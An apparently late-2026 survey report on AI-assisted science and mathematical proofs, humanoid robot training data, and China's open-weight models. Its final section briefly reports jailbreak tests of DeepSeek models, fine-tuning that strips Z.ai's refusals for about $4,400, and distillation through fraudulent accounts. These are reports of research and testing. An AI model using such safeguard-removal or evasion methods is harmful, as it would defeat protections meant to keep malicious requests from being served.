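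The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper describing Jewett's mixture. The staff also switched to better DNA and better bacterial extract in that round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Jewett called GPT-5's recipe "broadly similar" to his own, though he also told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". GPT-5 had suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper related ones, which was central to Jewett's savings, before it saw the paper, so it wasn't simply copying him.

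In the first three rounds, a second LLM scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scoring helped. If an LLM has trouble predicting which recipes will be good, there is also some reason to doubt how systems like Co-Scientist rank medical hypotheses.

The recipe may not work for other proteins. The team tried one of the leading mixtures on 12 others, and it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the need for experienced people to handle materials and improve procedures.

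OpenAI has also developed GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) presents the company's broader case for AI in that field. A specialized model may propose better experiments, but it can't shorten a 20-hour reaction or a clinical trial.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics has no such delays, and AI systems produced a series of historic proofs there between September and November.

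The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u feeds velocity back into itself in a similar way, but viscosity slows the fluid down, and for decades nobody could prove whether viscosity was always enough to prevent blowup.

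On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can occur under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions with a reward of $1 million each. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September 2026 article *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a very hard proof but relied on someone else to choose a promising route.

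On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of their own, made with heavy use of AI, that blowup can occur without any outside force. Together with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Terence Tao discussed both results that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Mathematicians worked with AI throughout, so these proofs are examples of collaboration rather than autonomous research.

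The second result was about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades without a proof that it made mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI proof that the "pure" version of the theory, which leaves out matter, does make sense. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and the other members objected in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The result solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle must have some mass (the "mass gap"), was still unsolved in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke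 to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

On 23 November Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with another. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A computer can still find the determinant in a few thousand steps, because adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, and repeating this can turn most of the entries into zeros. This method fails for the permanent because the row additions change its value, and the proofs show that computing it by any method takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than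 any fixed power of the table's size.

Scott Aaronson described the two proofs that month in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, said the theorem was "for now" the year's most important result in computational complexity.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from a simple and well-understood set, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. One consequence is that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. The number of primes up to x never differs from a standard smooth estimate by much more than √x · ln x.

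AI has also progressed rapidly in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, from October 2026, Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. For each problem, though, a person had already turned a vague question into a well-defined calculation.

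### Why mathematics moved faster

Large teams of agents suit mathematics because software can check their proofs quickly and cheaply. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and previous steps. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI improved on decades-old mathematical results by producing and checking many candidate solutions, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

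Making many attempts is much less useful when the test is unreliable. Suppose agents produce 10,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. A proof checker would pick out those 10 if each came with a valid proof. A laboratory test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones would pass 8 true ones and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the hypotheses that passed would be true. Scientists would then have to repeat the test or find a better one, and each round takes time and money.

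This also helps to explain why the Ginkgo project went so well. A robot can measure the brightness of the green glow in hundreds of mixtures at once, with results within a day. Even so, the four copies of each mixture typically differed by 17% after Ginkgo's staff had improved the procedure. A leukemia drug is much harder to test, because only trials in patients can show that it works.

A formal proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people must check that the statement means what they think it does. The checker also can't determine who deserves credit, so the Yang–Mills proof still needed a committee.

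### Does AI narrow what science studies?

If AI works best where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check, researchers who use it may crowd into those areas. Huckins's entry cites a study in *Nature* that supports this worry. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. When checked against expert judgments, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

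Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar topics ended up close together. They then measured how wide an area different samples of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers were following up the same few popular results without building on one another's work. AI research was most common on topics with the most data.

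The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have had such an effect yet, though their share is growing fast. The figures also provide little evidence about systems like Co-Scientist, because most of the period studied came before LLMs and the most common methods included much older statistical techniques.

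The study also does not prove that AI caused the differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and they would probably have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The narrowing has the same problem, because people who already work on data-rich topics have the most reason to use AI.

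*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that papers using AI score higher on measures of novelty as well as citations, particularly when researchers adapt the AI to their own field. The two studies can both be right, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group cluster around the same few topics.

### How much autonomy do scientists expect?

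The people building these systems disagree about how much of scientific research AI will take over. James Zou, who led the Virtual Lab with Pak, says AI can be "a primary driver of the whole process" of discovery. Smith and colleagues expect automated laboratories to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years, freeing scientists for harder problems. Shetty, one of those colleagues, still thinks people are good at choosing the questions, and doubts that computer models will ever make physical experiments unnecessary.

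Others want people to keep a permanent role. Zitnik describes a future in which AI constantly compares hypotheses with new results while scientists choose which experiments to run. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published the final Co-Scientist paper alongside a paper on a second multi-agent system. Both teams said that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. The journal's accompanying editorial was titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans".

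AI companies increasingly present their systems as the discoverers. On 23 September Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) (roughly "AI companies cast AI as the discoverer, out of step with how science works") reports the objection that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools, so singling out one tool makes little sense. The Yang–Mills committee's complaint about missing credit fits that objection, but it is a less persuasive reason to treat an AI system like a microscope, because AI systems, unlike microscopes, can write proofs.

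## Can recordings of human movement teach humanoid robots to work?

In his entry on humanoid data, James O'Donnell writes that robotics companies are betting that more recordings of human movement will improve robots, as more text improved LLMs. By late 2026, there was good evidence that such recordings help. The best humanoids could do a few chores in homes they had never entered, but failed almost half the time. In factories and warehouses, humanoids mostly moved parts and boxes.

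O'Donnell describes early, small-scale recording in laboratories, where people wearing cameras or holding grippers spent hours baking waffles and tidying desks. Researchers shared the data openly. Investment then rose sharply, reaching $6.1 billion for humanoids alone in 2025, and companies began competing for data.

### How a robot learns from recordings

Most of these projects use **imitation learning**. Developers collect recordings that pair camera images with the movements that followed, then train a neural network, called a policy, to reproduce those movements from the images.

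Let oₜ be what the robot senses at time t (camera images and the angles of its joints), aₜ the recorded action, and c the instruction, such as "fold the towel". The policy, written π, gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions. Training adjusts its parameters to make the average of

ln π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, c)

as high as possible over all the recordings. This is much like training an LLM to predict text, with movements in place of tokens. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a policy of this kind from the startup Physical Intelligence. It predicts 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots.

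A policy that copies well can still fail, because its own mistakes take it into situations the recordings don't cover. If a robot grips a towel too far from the corner, the towel hangs in an unfamiliar way and the next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose a policy has a small chance ε of going off course at each step and never recovers. Over T steps, it will average about εT²/2 steps off course, as long as εT is small. With ε = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000, or 20 seconds of movement, that is about 50 steps, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers immediately.

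Recordings of people recovering from mistakes are therefore valuable. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, taught a robot to handle parcels with just 8 hours of carefully chosen demonstrations. It kept those that included corrections, according to its *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*.

Differences between demonstrators cause another problem. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages the two will knock the cup over. Ai and colleagues label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the policy can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them. When the robot is working, the software sets the labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, policies trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while policies trained without the labels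 sometimes got worse.

### Where the data come from

| Source | What it captures well | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every movement of a simulated robot | Very low per hour, once someone has built the simulation | Realistic cloth, clutter and contact |
| Teleoperation | The real robot's camera images and commands | High, since each recording needs a robot and a trained operator | Variety, because the robot has to be there |
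| Motion-capture suits | The positions of a person's joints | Moderate | Forces, and usually what the person saw |
| First-person video | Hands, objects and many different places | Low, since a phone is enough | Forces, exact hand positions and robot commands |

Companies often combine these sources. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and walking that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion, which Figure had converted to fit the robot's joints. The controller practiced in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. If each ran at normal speed, one hour would provide almost 23 years of practice. (Learned world models can supply simulations too.)

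Video is the easiest source of movement data to expand, but it doesn't directly record force. Software can estimate a hand's path from the images, but not how hard the fingers press. That matters in Chinese garment factories, where robots from the company Aitu have to separate two pieces of fabric. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that too much force distorts the fabric, while too little fails to pick it up.

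Walking through a room depends much less on touch, and video alone has been enough to teach it. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to follow commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table" from human video, without any robot demonstrations.

### Who makes the recordings

Much of the work goes to people with no background in robotics. Micro1 uses gig workers in Nigeria, India and Argentina. Chinese training centers employ people to produce movement data, and some delivery staff wear sensors on the job. O'Donnell sees signs of a surreal future in which manual workers become data collectors. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* describes workers near Shenzhen who use VR headsets and motion-tracking gear to control humanoids for workplaces such as factories and convenience stores.

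Figure collects video through an app called Index. After four months, the app had 44,000 weekly users, who had uploaded over 16 million videos, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. Figure had paid contributors $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate for all four months, the pay would come to about $3 per hour of video. Uploads probably started more slowly, which would make the true average higher.

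The recordings raise questions about consent. Index invites people to film themselves making beds or serving café guests, and households can book a contributor to help with chores. Contributors choose to take part, but their families, coworkers and customers may appear in the videos too. Figure describes checks for quality, fraud and duplicates, but no procedure for obtaining bystanders' consent or blurring their faces. Employees may also find it hard to refuse an employer who wants recordings, even if they suspect that the robots will replace them. Withdrawing consent later has limited effect, because deleting a video doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

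### Do more recordings make better robots?

*EgoScale* (2026) offers some of the clearest evidence that recordings of human movement can teach robots to work. It trained a policy for robot hands on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each doubling of the data reduced the prediction error by about the same amount, and the robots' performance also improved. Each further gain therefore takes more video, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps only about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

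Variety in the training data also matters a great deal. Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model, π0.5, on about 400 hours of recordings from the mobile robots it was going to test, along with data from other robots, many other homes and the web. The model had a success rate of 83%, which fell to 57% without the recordings from other homes. With π0.7, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance far more than removing a random fifth.

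Models may also need robot data to learn from human video. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models became better at learning from human video as they trained on more varied robot data. In one test, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by color. Models with little or no earlier training on robot data represented human and robot movements very differently, so what they learned from one didn't carry over to the other. On this evidence, human video can reduce the need for teleoperation but probably can't replace it.

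### π0.7: new tasks and unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. The model learned from robot demonstrations, failed attempts, first-person human video and web data. Ai and colleagues report that its success rate was often above 90% on tasks it had seen in training. The rate was 60% to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

In the most impressive test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The company had recorded T-shirt folding on much smaller arms but had no laundry recordings from the large ones. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who had also folded shirts only with other robots. These were the operators' first attempts at folding shirts with the large arms, and they would presumably have improved with practice. π0.7 also changed its technique, gripping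 the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller arms had often tilted the gripper.

Longer tasks were harder. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 completed only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used such instructions to train a second model to coach the robot in the person's place. Researchers found only two of their own recordings that involved an air fryer, plus some in a public dataset. But Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a large collection it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

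π0.7 is good evidence for training on large and varied data, but weaker evidence for humanoids. All the robots in its tests were arms, some of them on wheeled bases, so none had to balance on two legs.

### Helix 2.5: chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure ran a more direct test in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) (roughly "Figure sends a robot into strangers' homes unprepared for the first time").

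腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (roughly "Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots' housework") explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test. Partial successes didn't count, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure had trained the robots on all three chores in other places, but it had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots.

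An otherwise identical model that had not been trained on Index succeeded in only 9% of trials. The human recordings helped a great deal, but the baseline was weak because it started from random parameters. Robot developers usually start from a model already trained on images and language, as Figure did with Helix 02. A baseline built that way would have been fairer and would probably have scored above 9%.

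The success rate is also still low for a household product. If the outcomes are independent, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time will complete three chores in a row only 18% of the time. The robot is slow, too. In one video it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, as 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) (roughly "Figure's new model does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes") points out.

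### How many hours would be enough?

O'Donnell asks how many thousands of recorded moments, such as someone opening a microwave, a robot would need to learn to cook dinner. One task in one place can take only a few hours of recordings, and Figure's parcel handler needed 8. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours per task for most of a set of very fiddly tasks, such as turning a key. However, the average success rate was about 52%, and the robots started with a model that already had much more training.

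Chores in unfamiliar homes seem to need far more recordings. At 43,200 hours a day, Index would collect about 1.3 million hours in a month. If Figure's filters removed half of one month's uploads and Helix 2.5 learned from the rest, it used about 650,000 hours to reach its 56% success rate. This is a rough guess, but the scale is realistic, since *HumanNet* (2026) describes a research collection of a million hours of human video.

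Rivière and Denain think a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at around $20,000. To get there, Helix 2.5's failure rate would have to fall from 44% to 10%. The amount of data this would take depends heavily on how much each doubling helps:

- If each doubling removes 30% of the remaining failures, Figure needs about 18 times as much data, or 12 million hours. With half of the uploads filtered out, Index could collect that in about 18 months.
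- If each doubling removes only 10%, Figure needs about 17,000 times as much, or 11 billion hours. That would take Index about 1,400 years.

Figure says performance rises predictably with the amount of Index data, so it may already know which case is closer. Better training methods could also reduce the total, as they have for LLMs.

### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots can work more easily in factories than in homes because a company can arrange the workplace around them. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid spent ten months of 2025 placing metal parts for welding. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW installed extra safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the trial.

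In China, the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and says they are 99% reliable and as fast as people. Rivière and Denain find this notable because the cables bend and sag. They also argue that a human shape is rarely best for industrial work. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that handles thousands of kinds of warehouse items at close to human speed.

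The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than before. But HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing Counterpoint Research, attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. A robot can be useful there just by attracting attention, so shipments are weak evidence of how well humanoids do physical work.

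### Staged videos and remote operators

Skeptics warn that videos of humanoid robots make the robots look more capable than they are. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a robot dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. He said many startups "prey on that" to raise money.

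The journalist James Vincent made a similar point in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). Companies select their best footage, and a person with a VR headset may be controlling the robot. Vincent estimated that US companies had only about a dozen humanoids deployed in factories at the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a real success is only a start, because making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

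Developers have answered some of this criticism with better evidence. Figure released about four hours of video from its home trials and had the results judged blind. Physical Intelligence published its air fryer failure, and in October 2026 it announced that it was letting outside developers run its latest models on their own robots. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence's researchers also use reinforcement learning, so that robots learn from their own attempts and get past the limits of imitation.

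Some companies defend remote operators as a temporary way to make robots useful while collecting data. 1X tells buyers of NEO, its $20,000 home robot, that they can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks. Telling buyers this is more honest than staging a video, but the remote sessions may let a stranger see inside the home. Salvador advises buyers to find out when operators connect, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

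Human help also affects the cost. In a trial at a laundry business, a robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person has to take over for the remaining 8%, each robot needs almost five minutes of human work per hour. One operator could look after at most 12 robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time.

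## Why do Chinese laboratories give their models away?

In the entry on China's open source bet, Caiwei Chen argues that DeepSeek was only the start of a wave of Chinese companies that now build open models and export the approach. Their motives seem mostly practical. Free models bring them users, outside improvements and a worldwide reputation, and much of the computing happens on other people's machines. By December 2026 the strategy had attracted users but had been much less successful at making money.

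### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts an AI model as open source only if the developer releases detailed information about the training data as well as the parameters. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, meets that standard because the institute publishes the data too. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models don't meet it, and neither do Meta's Llama models.

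Chinese politicians and newspapers still tend to say "open source". Scientific American points out that President Xi Jinping's call for "open source, collaboration and sharing", at a Shanghai conference in 2026, blurs the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, concedes in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that for AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Without the training data, a user can test how a model behaves but can't check what it learned from.

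### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and came with a license that allows almost any use. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

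Alibaba was already releasing its Qwen models, in sizes small enough for a laptop and large enough for a data center. In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax also published large models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Tencent sped up its open releases from May 2025, while ByteDance opened selected components and continued to compete through its apps. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, People's Daily called Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

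The government's detailed plans came after R1. According to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, the "AI+" plan was approved on 31 July 2025 and includes targets for the number of open models at different levels of performance. State policy may help explain why companies have kept releasing models, but it explains less well why DeepSeek started releasing them.

### What the companies gain

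A little-known company can get attention by giving away a useful model. It can also reach customers who would never send their data to a server in China, because they can run the model on their own machines.

When a laboratory gives a model away, outside developers adapt it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. People had built over 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted 189 official American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard, and 1,792 that other people had derived from such models. The original developer doesn't automatically benefit from a variant, but it can copy good ideas, and programmers who know Qwen are likely to choose Qwen again.

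Open weights also ease the shortage of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists training, running models and safety testing as the activities that suffer. If customers run a released model on their own chips, the developer can use its scarce ones to train the next model. Running a model can take as much computation as training it. By the usual rule of thumb, a token takes three times as much arithmetic in training as in ordinary use, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that point after processing 45 trillion tokens for users. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes 45 days.

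*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds two less friendly motives, national prestige and the wish to undercut American companies that charge for access. The second is plausible, since a free model that is nearly as good limits what a rival can charge, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary price competition.

### How many people use them

The best-known figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions. It found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American developers accounted for 15.8% (some reports give 15.86%). It was the first time China had been ahead.

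The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For this comparison, they also counted only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. One popular program, for example, downloads a small 2022 model from Meta every time its developers run their tests.

China's lead in downloads is less impressive than it sounds. More than half of the downloads were of models from individuals with no listed affiliation (33.8%) or from international and online groups (23.8%). One such group, which repackages other developers' models to run on home computers, had 16.4% of all downloads, almost as many as China's 17.1%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone made up 14.2 percentage points of China's share. The count also covered image, speech and video models.

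*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only about 1,500 leading language models. It counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models from November 2023 to March 2026, compared with 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. China's share is much higher than in the earlier study, partly because the report leaves out hobbyists' models and most other kinds of AI.

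Downloads are a poor measure of use. A bank might download a model once and use it to answer a million customers, while a programmer's automated tests might download the same model every hour. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need little computing power and are common in automated testing.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, records how many tokens each model processes. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists use in research on LLMs.

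| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Downloads of leading open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New variants of those models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens processed by top open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand |
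| Open models in papers that used one model family | 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and models are not typical and its rankings can change very quickly. For example, a new model from the phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2% of these tokens within about a month. But all the measures since 2025 put China first, so its lead is probably real.

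American models do better when the comparison accounts for size. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 on this measure after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. But GPT-OSS had little competition in its size class, which made a high score easier to reach.

### How distillation works

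**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The model that provides the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. A company that wants to teach its model to program might proceed as follows:

1. It collects a large set of programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher writes out.
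3. It runs the programs and discards those that fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.
5. It tests the student and collects more examples of whatever it still gets wrong.

Step 4 uses the same penalty as ordinary training, with the teacher's text in place of human writing.

Distillation saves a lot of trial and error. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about that many to find one success to learn from, whereas a good teacher model may supply one immediately. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. With their own models, they can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

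### The dispute over distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It called distillation generally legitimate, but said these companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

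In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list in a US government advisory. The agencies described resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks the first. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

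Critics replied that AI companies have generally trained on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. *US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), an editorial in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba bought in 2016, dismissed American officials' claims as "tired accusations". DeepSeek had answered an earlier charge from OpenAI during the peer review of its R1 paper in 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain some AI-written text.

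The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's account is wrong. Outsiders can't check that account, because Anthropic has not published its logs and the Chinese companies have not published their training data.

Distillation could have helped the Chinese companies considerably, but it probably doesn't explain all of their progress. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so distillation on this scale could not replace the first stage of training. Later stages need far less data. DeepSeek turned several small Qwen and Llama models into good reasoners with about 800,000 examples from R1, so 13 million exchanges could be very valuable. But the Chinese companies also publish designs that work, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, and a company can't get those from a chatbot's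 answers.

### Tests of censorship and security

Chinese law requires public AI services to respect the government's limits on political speech, and this affects how the models answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%.

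Anyone with the weights can try to train this behavior away. The American search company Perplexity tried this in February 2025 with a version of R1 called R1 1776. Refusals are fairly simple to remove because they are easy to notice, but slanted answers are harder to find, particularly when a model summarizes documents and no one reads the originals.

Politically sensitive terms in a request can also affect the code a model writes. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the programs R1 wrote had serious security flaws when the request contained no such terms. The share rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

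In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of how easily people could misuse DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These results are now over a year old, and the models have changed.

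People can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including an American one, so better safeguards would not solve the problem. Z.ai's newest model refused about 95% of harmful requests. Further training, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut its refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of part of a congressional report.

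### How far behind are they?

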